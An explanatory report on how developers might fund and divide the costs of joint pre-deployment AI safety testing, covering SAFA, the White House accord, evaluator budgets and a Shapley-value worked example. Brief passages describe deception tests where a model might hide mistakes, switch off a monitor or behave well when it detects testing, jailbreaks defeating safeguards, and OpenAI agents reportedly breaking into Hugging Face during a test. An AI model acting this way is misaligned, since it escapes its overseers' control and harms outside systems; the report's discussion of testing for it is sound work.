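# Cost-sharing and opt-out rules for joint pre-deployment AI safety testing

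## How frontier models are tested jointly today, and who pays

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases an AI model to customers or the public. Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability, do much of this testing themselves but increasingly let outsiders do some of it. Evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or check the developer's safety measures. They now include government institutes, nonprofits and consulting firms.

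Testing is joint when several developers fund it, run it or rely on it together. The participants need a cost-sharing rule, which is a formula for dividing the bill. They also have to decide who pays less or nothing, whether a member may skip a shared test when it has good evidence of its own, and what a member owes if it leaves. Chemical makers, brokerage firms and drug companies have long worked under such rules, but AI developers mostly have not. AI developers have a handful of voluntary arrangements, and in most of them one party pays. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a shared body, but nobody has announced its fees.

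### What the tests examine

Some tests measure what a malicious user could do with a model. For cyber capabilities, testers give the model ordinary hacking tools, have it attack software with known flaws or a practice network, and record how far it gets. For biology, they ask it to plan an experiment or work out why one failed, and compare its answers with those of specialists. In a slower and more expensive design, testers give novices laboratory tasks, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups' results.

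Testing for deception needs another approach, because testers want to know what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. They build a situation in which the model would gain by misleading the people in charge, for instance by hiding a mistake or switching off a monitor, and then read its actions and any reasoning it has written down. A model may recognise the situation as a test and behave well for that reason, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a clean result in biology testing.

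Testers also attack the model's safeguards, which are its training to refuse certain requests and the filters around it. They use jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a refusal, and see how much effort a success takes.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lists similar tests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, his proposal for a common standards body, discussed below. They cover cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains", as well as whether AI agents try to get round their guardrails or show signs of deception. He would also have assessors check that a model's reasoning stays in text that people can read.

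A bad test result can delay a model's release. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing had found it below the company's safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Tests can also cause damage. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source code and models, according to 李's article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Evaluators of models this capable therefore have to pay for containment as well as for good test questions.

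### Present arrangements and their payers

Developers can share a test, an evaluator or a fund, and each affects costs differently. If two companies run the same test on their own models, their results become comparable, but each still pays for its own testing. If they use the same evaluator, it can spread the cost of building its tests over both companies, whoever pays. Only a pooled fund, which several developers pay into to finance the evaluator, creates a common bill to divide. Today, developers share evaluators fairly often, tests sometimes, and funds almost never.

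Governments run the largest shared evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Taxpayers pay the testers' salaries and the cost of building the tests. Developers contribute in kind, by providing access to the unreleased model and the engineering time needed to set up that access.

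In late 2024 the two government institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and Anthropic did not have to hire anyone for the work. They tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and its safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's tests.

Publicly funded testing appeals to developers, but legislatures and ministries decide how much of it there is. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt CAISI has the expertise or the money to examine increasingly complex models properly. These doubts come from companies that would like a larger part in setting the standards, which is a reason to discount them somewhat. They are still plausible, though, and they make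 up much of the case for bringing in industry money.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the tests could reach the underlying models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes.

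In this exercise, the two companies bartered testing work. Each company's staff tested the other's models, and neither company reported a payment between them. This arrangement suits two companies of similar size with similar testing teams. It gets awkward with six companies, or with a newcomer that has a model worth testing but no testing team to lend. The exercise also covered models already on the market, so it was joint testing but not pre-deployment testing.

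Philanthropy pays for some of the rest. METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, is funded mainly by donations. Its policy has been to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Several developers rely on METR's work, so donors in effect subsidise some very rich companies. This funding means METR does not need any one developer's business, though it still needs developers' permission to see a model before release.

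In the developer-pays model, each developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. Anthropic's September 2026 arrangement with Accenture, the consulting firm, is an example. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. Under this model, developers don't have to negotiate with competitors, and work can start as soon as two parties sign a contract. But the evaluator depends for income on the company it is judging, a conflict of interest that the other arrangements avoid or reduce.

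The AI Safety Fund is the closest AI has come to a pooled fund. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. That October, the Forum set up the fund with more than $10 million from its members and several philanthropists. The fund makes research grants, some for better ways to evaluate models, but it does not pay to test particular models before release, which is the recurring and expensive part of the work.

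No current arrangement requires developers to share the cost of pre-deployment tests. Taxpayers, donors or the developer of the model being tested pay for them.

### Hassabis's proposal

In his July 2026 framework, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private, industry-funded body that governs its members, usually under government supervision. The AI body would also have federal oversight, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

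Hassabis says funding "would need to be substantial" because the body would have to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale testing. He expects that most of the money would probably come from industry, but does not say how companies would divide their share or who would pay the rest.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, update them regularly, and class any model that scored high enough as a frontier model and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Frontier labs would at first share their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. Labs would also work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. The body would initially write its tests in consultation with the labs and revise them perhaps every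 quarter. Later it would build held-out tests, which the labs never see and so cannot train their models to pass.

Models below the threshold, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt. The exemption would not depend on a model's country of origin or on whether its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are open or closed.

A model has to be benchmarked before anyone knows whether it counts as frontier, and Hassabis does not say whether the body or the developer would pay for that screening. The exemption applies to individual models, so a large company with one frontier model and ten small ones would submit only the frontier model. A fee based on the number of models tested would therefore be very different from one based on company size.

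"Up to 30 days" also sets only a maximum, so on a literal reading a lab could comply by handing over its model two days before launch. A full 30 days would be a real sacrifice, though. David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026). For a company on that schedule, the delay might well cost more than any testing fee.

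### From the proposal to SAFA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a common standards body before Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Hassabis approved of the essay and pointed to his own proposal. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 24 September, the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

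By then it had lost the part of Hassabis's design that gave it force. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

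A purely private SAFA cannot make its tests a condition of selling in the United States. A developer that stays out can release its models as before. It can also read whatever standards SAFA publishes and enjoy any public confidence that SAFA's work creates, all without paying. Economists call this free riding. In Hassabis's version the eventual legal requirement would have dealt with most of it. Without one, SAFA has to be worth joining, and what it charges becomes part of that calculation. (Cooperation among three leading competitors also raises antitrust doubts.)

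SAFA remains a plan. According to the better-sourced reports from late September, which cite unnamed people familiar with the talks, the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of the three had announced its founding by early December, though at least one news aggregator has described it as launched. At the time of those reports, the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and had not yet contacted some of them.

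According to 李, SAFA would have four jobs:

- supporting third-party testing of models before deployment
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- accrediting outside auditors

Probably the most important open question for cost-sharing is whether SAFA should also test models itself. If it only writes standards and accredits auditors, it needs an office and a modest expert staff, and each developer would go on hiring its own auditor. Three companies of this size could split that bill almost any way they liked. Testing models would require computing power, secure facilities and scarce specialists for every major release. Hassabis's argument for substantial industry funding was about a body that tests models. Some members of the working group want SAFA to run tests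 in addition to CAISI's, but nobody has decided how the two would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

Membership is also open. SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, and some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers in particular would have little say in the standards. 李 also quotes a blunter sceptic, who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum, as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by founding another organisation. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined. The published accounts give no budget, fee schedule or rule for dividing costs.

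### The White House accord

While SAFA was taking shape, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" overtook it. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed this voluntary 308-word pledge on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will make sure that those controls work, and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" will also assess whether they do. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems they identify. The signatories also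 agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, according to the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

None of these clauses provides for a common fund, a fee or a division of costs. The accord also does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The natural reading is that each of the six companies finds and pays its own auditor, as in the developer-pays model. The published clauses do not prevent several signatories from hiring the same firm, but each would still pay separately.

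Zuckerberg began thinking about what would become the accord during a state dinner the week before, a source told Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. According to ETV Bharat, Meta believes companies should answer for the safety of their own products, without any outside body, public or private, in charge of them. The accord opens with a similar position: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under its four commitments, no signatory examines another's model. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 but not the accord.

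The September text set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed when they met on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

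The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign an engagement letter on 30 December, meet its deadline, and release several models before the auditor reported. Four weeks is also a short time to agree on a shared evaluator, let alone a shared fund, so the timetable favours separate contracts. Once six separate auditors are at work, a pooled arrangement will have to replace those contracts. Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times. It does leave room for later legislation, and some state laws and federal bills already deal with outside verification.

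### Five ways of standing apart

A developer can fall short of full participation in joint testing in five ways. These have different effects on who pays and which models go through the shared test, though news reports tend to conflate them.

| Term | What happens | Still in the arrangement? | Still pays? | Takes the shared test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to join | The developer never enters | No | No | No |
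| Exemption | A rule excuses a class of developers or models from payment, testing or both | Usually | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Opt-out | The developer skips a particular test, usually on stated grounds and with evidence of its own | Yes | Normally, though the rules could reduce its share | Not that one |
| Withdrawal | The developer leaves after having joined | No | Possibly, for costs already incurred | No |
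| Dissent | The developer objects to a standard, a result or a decision, and stays bound by it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which gives no reasons. Microsoft has had its own testing agreement with CAISI since May, so declining one arrangement is weak evidence of a company's attitude to testing in general.

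People most often confuse exemptions with opt-outs. An exemption comes from the rules and applies to everyone in a class, without the developer having to argue for it. Hassabis's exemption, for example, would cover all models below his threshold. An opt-out is one developer's choice about one test, and someone has to judge whether its reasons are good enough. Suppose a company has just paid a specialist laboratory for a thorough biology evaluation and asks to skip the shared one. If the body agrees, the company has opted out of that test, but it remains a member and still takes the cyber and deception tests. Hassabis's framework has no opt-out provision, and the reports on SAFA mention none.

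A company that withdrew from the accord would face no penalty, because the text sets none. Withdrawing from a body with a pooled fund is harder, because the other members may have hired staff and bought computing power while counting on the departing member's share. Dissent is the mildest of the five. A SAFA member that thought a new deception test was badly designed could vote against it and record its objection, then run the test and pay for it like everyone else.

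Meta could be seen as either exempt from joint testing or declining to join it. 李 reports that Meta is not expected to be among the developers assessed in SAFA's first round, because the definition of a frontier model is still vague, but that SAFA's standards could apply to it later if its models crossed the threshold. However, Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, which sounds more like a refusal. If Meta is exempt, a more capable model would bring it into the tests and perhaps require it to help pay for them. That would not happen if Meta has declined, and SAFA would have no way to charge it without legal backing.

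## What joint testing costs and how the bill can be divided

SAFA has no published budget, so any estimate of its costs has to start from what testing costs elsewhere. Those prices range from about $10 for one attempt at one hacking task to the roughly £60 million a year that the British government spends on UK AISI. The range is so wide partly because building a test and running it are very different expenses. The builder pays once, however many models are tested later, and each extra model adds only the cost of running the test. Economists call spending that serves several participants at once a common cost. Joint testing saves money mainly by spreading common costs, which are the costs a cost-sharing rule has to divide.

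### Where the money goes

Few people can design a good test for a frontier model, and AI companies compete to hire them. METR pays technical staff such as research engineers $200,000 to $340,000 a year, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Senior technical experts in the European offices of leading AI companies earn $241,000 to $422,000, not counting shares, and a few roles pay more than $724,000. At METR's rates, twenty research engineers would cost a shared testing body $4 million to $6.8 million a year in salaries alone. Governments struggle to match these salaries. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

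Much of the specialists' time goes into building tests. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI (which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale held them out so that no developer could train on them. Scale has since run about 30 frontier models through the test. Neither partner has said what DualChem cost, but testing another model would add almost nothing to the cost of writing and checking the questions.

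Tests also need replacing as models improve, because once every strong model gets nearly everything right, a test no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, so METR had to design longer ones. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's limited cyber set, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A body that tests frontier models should therefore expect to pay for new tests repeatedly. A test stops being useful for the most capable models first, and a developer with weaker models could have gone on using it. A cost-sharing rule has to settle whether that developer should help pay for the replacement.

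The computing power for a single test run can cost little. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, let models work on cyber tasks for far longer than usual, in UK AISI's case for up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest runs approached $100. The total grows because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. Two hundred tasks with ten attempts each, at $10 an attempt, would cost $20,000 for one model.

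Public benchmarks cost similar amounts to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running each test eight times to show how reliable the scores are would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model.

The price also depends heavily on the model and the test. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific rather than dangerous skills, cost $43 to run on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and $3,272 on Claude Fable 5. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average of $13 per evaluation for its cheapest benchmark. Its team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on a set of web-browsing tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Most of these figures are what an outside customer would pay. A developer running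 its own model pays only for the computing, and evaluators with free access pay even less, so part of this cost never appears in anyone's testing budget.

Running costs will probably grow as models improve. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On one practice network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. If 50 million tokens cost $60, as in UK AISI's most expensive runs, an attempt that uses a billion costs about $1,200, and a hundred such tasks with ten attempts each cost $1.2 million per model. Falling token prices could reduce that considerably, but running costs of this size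 would no longer be small compared with the cost of building the tests.

Secure facilities are harder to price. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers often give it models with weakened safeguards or none, and that its agreements allow for tests in classified environments. An evaluator that holds such a model has to protect it from theft and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, also has to prevent it from getting out. The developer also wants to protect its trade secrets, while the evaluator doesn't want the developer to watch the tests and train for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to handle these concerns, such as work on the developer's premises, monitored laptops, and special hardware that hides each side's material from the other. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried the hardware, but only on small systems that no customer uses. *The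 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what developers and evaluators have put in place. Closing that gap would be a common cost, since one well-built facility could serve several developers in turn.

The developer's own engineers have to set up access, prepare the version without safeguards, keep it running and answer questions. Deeper tests take more of their time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on risks from AI agents inside companies, and one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Anthropic staff had to arrange and supervise that work. No developer has published what such help costs it, and a pooled fund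 would have to decide whether to count that help as a contribution.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. If the developer loses those sales for the full 30 days of Hassabis's review, the delay costs $150 million. The loss is much smaller if customers wait, or if the review overlaps with work the developer had to finish before launch anyway. No formula can spread this cost over the members, but the body can affect it through its testing capacity. If two members submit models in the same week and only one team can run the classified tests, one member has to wait.

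### What evaluators spend in practice

UK AISI has the largest published budget of any evaluator of frontier models. DSIT (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without giving a period. If spread over four years, the addition would raise the £60 million annual budget by half. The money supports more than 100 technical staff, and AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. An industry body copying UK AISI would have to rent that computing power or borrow it from its members, so £60 million a year understates the cost of copying it.

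CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wants to raise its spending on the center from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). A bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

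By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Its budgets up to then total roughly $27 million, so even if all of that had gone to evaluations, they would have cost less than $700,000 each on average. This average is crude because CAISI also does research and works on standards, and some evaluations must have been far larger than others.

It is nevertheless close to what Brundage and colleagues expect a private audit to cost. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit lasting several weeks to a few months and relying heavily on what the company says would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A months-long audit based mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly might cost $1 million or more. Continuous auditing that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors might cost several million dollars a year, but nobody yet knows how to do it properly. Brundage and colleagues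 think automation could make audits cheaper, unless auditors spend the savings on more computing.

By these figures, if a SAFA only accredits auditors, the main expense would be the audits, which would total about $6 million if all six signatories of the White House accord bought the $1 million kind. If it also tests, the bill would be closer to UK AISI's or the one Obernolte has in mind for CAISI, around $100 million a year. The formula for dividing that would still matter little to Google, but it could determine whether a smaller developer joins.

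### Which costs the members share

Evaluators and developers now pay for much of the same work several times. Hugging Face describes a developer running a set of benchmarks, an academic group repeating part of the set, an auditor rerunning it on the versions of interest, and a journalist paying again to check the published scores. Most of them publish a single number and keep the detailed records private, so others can't build on the earlier runs. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint body of developers and evaluators partly for this reason. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, thought uncoordinated evaluators were putting their effort in the wrong places.

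Some sharing happens without a fund. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, for anyone to use free of charge. METR's donors paid for it, and at least one government unit uses it.

Some duplication is worth paying for, though, because two teams that test the same model independently can catch each other's mistakes. A single shared test suite might leave the same blind spot in every developer's results. Brundage and colleagues also mention the worry that an auditor working for several AI companies could carry information between them. A joint body would have to spend some of its savings on keeping each client's confidential information from the others.

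To divide the bill, members can ask whether each cost would disappear if a particular developer left. The developer would most simply bear the costs that would disappear, such as the computing for a run on its model and the engineers' time spent helping with that run. The members need a formula for sharing the common costs that would remain, including the salaries of the people who wrote the test, the secure building, and most of the work of replacing old questions.

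### Four rules, one example

Suppose there are four developers, A, B, C and D, in descending order of capability. All four need a basic suite of tests, which costs $40 million a year. A, B and C also need a cyber range (a practice network for hacking tests), which costs $30 million. Only A and B have models capable enough to need classified tests, which cost $20 million. The numbers are invented, but the $90 million total is about the size of UK AISI's budget.

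If each developer paid for its own tests, A and B would spend $90 million each, C $70 million and D $40 million, for a total of $290 million. Testing jointly would cost only $90 million in total, because one basic suite and one cyber range can serve everyone. The four rules below divide the $200 million saving differently.

In the formulas, N is the whole group, n is the number of members, and C(S) is the cost of all the tests that a group S needs. Member i pays xᵢ.

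**Equal shares.** Each member pays the total divided by the number of members:

xᵢ = C(N) / n

Each of the four pays $22.5 million. Nobody has to disclose anything or argue about the split. But D pays as much as A, even though it uses less than half of the programme.

**Shares proportional to revenue.** If Rᵢ is the revenue of member i and R is the revenue of all members together, then

xᵢ = C(N) × Rᵢ / R

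If A has 50% of the revenue, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%, they pay $45 million, $27 million, $13.5 million and $4.5 million. This rule suits a body that wants small companies to join, but the body would have to decide which revenue to count. Google earns most of its money from advertising and Anthropic earns nearly all of its from AI models, so total revenue and AI revenue would produce very different bills for the two.

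**A fee per model tested.** If member i submits mᵢ models and all members together submit M, a fee that covers the common costs leads to

xᵢ = C(N) × mᵢ / M

Say A submits four models, B three, C two and D one. The fee is then $9 million a model, and the developers pay $36 million, $27 million, $18 million and $9 million. But most of this money pays for building tests, and building costs don't rise with the number of models. If A cancels two submissions, the body saves a little on computing but has to raise the fee for the remaining eight models to $11.25 million each. A developer could save a lot by skipping a test for a borderline model or by presenting two models as versions of one, and a safety body shouldn't encourage either. A small fee that covers only the cost of the run avoids most of this problem, but the members then need another rule for dividing the remaining costs.

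**The Shapley value.** Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed this rule in 1953. Imagine that the members join one after another, and that each pays whatever its arrival adds to the bill. The result depends on the order, so the rule takes the average over all possible orders. As a formula,

xᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and s is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to the bill when it joins after them.

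Four developers can join in 24 orders. D joins first in six of them and adds the full $40 million cost of the basic suite. In the other 18, the suite already exists and D adds nothing, so its average is $10 million. C joins first in six orders and adds $70 million for the basic suite and the cyber range. In two orders, only D joins before C, and C adds the $30 million range. In the remaining 16, A or B has already joined and everything C needs exists, so C adds nothing. C's average is (6 × 70 + 2 × 30) / 24, or $20 million. The same calculation gives $30 million each for A and B.

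A shortcut for costs like these is to divide the cost of each test equally among the developers that need it, then add up each developer's shares. Developers pay $10 million each for the basic suite, which four of them use, $10 million each for the cyber range, which three use, and $10 million each for the classified tests, which two use. Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen showed in 1973 that airport landing charges can work this way. All aircraft share the cost of the first stretch of runway because they all need it, and only large aircraft pay for the last stretch because smaller ones don't need it.

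| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | Fee per model | Shapley value | Testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22.5 | 45 | 36 | 30 | 90 |
| B | 22.5 | 27 | 27 | 30 | 90 |
| C | 22.5 | 13.5 | 18 | 20 | 70 |
| D | 22.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 10 | 40 |
| Total ($ million) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 290 |

The Shapley value also offers a way to divide the cost of replacing worn-out tests. If only A's and B's models have outgrown the old cyber range, A and B alone need the new one and should pay for it, while C keeps contributing to the old range. The weakness of this method is that someone has to determine which developers need which tests, and a great deal of money depends on the answer. In practice, cost-sharing bodies tend to use simpler fee schedules, often with a flat fee plus a charge that rises with size.

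### The stand-alone test

A member has an obvious complaint if it pays more inside the arrangement than it would pay outside. The stand-alone test rules this out. No member's payment may exceed its stand-alone cost, the price of getting the same testing without the others:

xᵢ ≤ C({i})

All four rules pass in the example, but revenue shares pass only because the company with the least capable model also happens to be the smallest. Suppose D were instead a very large company that came late to AI and had half of the members' total revenue. It would owe $45 million, although it could buy the basic suite for itself for $40 million. The other three would pay $45 million between them, which is less than the $50 million cost of the cyber range and the classified tests. D would therefore pay for the entire basic suite and for $5 million of testing that only its competitors use.

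Equal shares can fail too. If the classified tests cost $100 million instead of $20 million, the total is $170 million and each member owes $42.5 million, again more than D's $40 million. With the Shapley value, D still pays $10 million because its share excludes the cost of tests it doesn't need.

Groups of members can apply the same condition, since two or three of them might do better by setting up their own body. The payments of any group S should add up to no more than C(S), the cost of testing on its own. The Shapley value meets this stricter condition whenever a new member adds no more to a large group's costs than to those of a smaller group within it. This holds for tests that everyone can reuse, but might not if a larger membership required much more administration or if each new member wanted its data kept separate.

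A body that fears losing D could keep revenue shares but cap each member's payment at its stand-alone cost. D would then pay $40 million, and the others would have to pay $5 million more between them. D would be no worse off than if it tested alone, but it would gain nothing from joining.

The stand-alone cost is hard to estimate because it depends on what a developer would do otherwise. The example assumes that D would build a $40 million suite, but D might instead let CAISI test its model for free and buy a $500,000 audit to satisfy the White House accord. D may consider this good enough, even though it is not the same testing. In that case, D should pay no more than $500,000 for joint testing, and all four rules charge it far more. As long as governments test for free and nobody requires more, a body that builds expensive tests will find it hard to show its weaker members that joining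 saves them money.

### What no rule can do

So far the example has assumed that the members want all three sets of tests and that everyone knows who needs which. In reality, each developer knows best what a test is worth to it in safer products, fewer lawsuits or customers' trust. A good rule would use that knowledge to fund every test that is worth more to the members as a group than it costs, and no others. It would also collect exactly what the tests cost and make it each member's best strategy to report a test's value honestly, whatever the others report.

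In general, no rule can do all three. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved this in the 1970s for goods that everyone in a group enjoys together. In 2001, Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker found the same conflict for shared services that can be withheld from people who don't pay. A shared test can be either. Everybody benefits when a test keeps a dangerous model off the market, but the testing body can withhold its facilities and certificate from a developer that hasn't paid.

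The cyber range shows how the conflict arises. Suppose it is worth $14 million to A, $12 million to B and $8 million to C. Its total value of $34 million exceeds its $30 million cost, so the three should build it.

One natural rule is to ask each developer what the range is worth to it and divide the cost in proportion to the answers. If everyone is honest, C pays about $7.1 million. If C claims a value of only $5 million, the answers still add up to $31 million, which is enough for the range to go ahead, and C pays about $4.8 million. A and B can make the same calculation. If all three understate their values by a fifth, the total falls to $27.2 million, which is too little to cover the cost, so the range isn't built even though all three wanted it.

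To get an honest answer from C, the body has to make C's payment independent of that answer. It can do this by charging each developer only the part of the cost that the other two's values don't cover. A and B together value the range at $26 million, so C pays $4 million. By the same reasoning, A pays $10 million and B pays $8 million. C can no longer lower its bill by understating its value, and if it reports less than $4 million, the range it wanted doesn't go ahead. Honesty is the best strategy for all three, and the range goes ahead exactly when it is worth its cost to them as a group. But the payments total $22 million, and the range costs $30 million. The body could add charges that don't depend on what the payer reports, and in this case $8 million of them would cover the shortfall. But Green and Laffont proved that no such charges make the payments match the cost for every set of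 values the members might have.

The third possibility is to insist on a balanced budget and fixed offers. The body offers the range to all three for $10 million each. C declines because the range is worth only $8 million to it. The price for A and B then rises to $15 million, and both decline. Nobody had a reason to lie, and the body has no costs left to cover, but a worthwhile test doesn't happen. Moulin and Shenker showed that among rules of this kind, the one that sets its offers by the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss. That is a decent reason to use the Shapley value if a body must cover its costs, though it still leaves A, B and C without a cyber range.

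Economists have found ways around the theorem by relaxing its requirements. In the 1970s, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a rule that balances the budget and chooses efficiently, but it makes honesty each member's best choice only on average, assuming the others are honest. The designer also has to know how likely each possible set of values is, and some members may expect to lose by taking part. Both are problems for a new voluntary body in a fast-moving industry.

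The theorem matters most if developers report their own needs. Under the Shapley value, if C falsely claims that its models don't need the cyber range, its bill falls from $20 million to $10 million, and A's and B's bills each rise from $30 million to $35 million. The false claim also reduces safety, because a model that should have faced the cyber tests avoids them.

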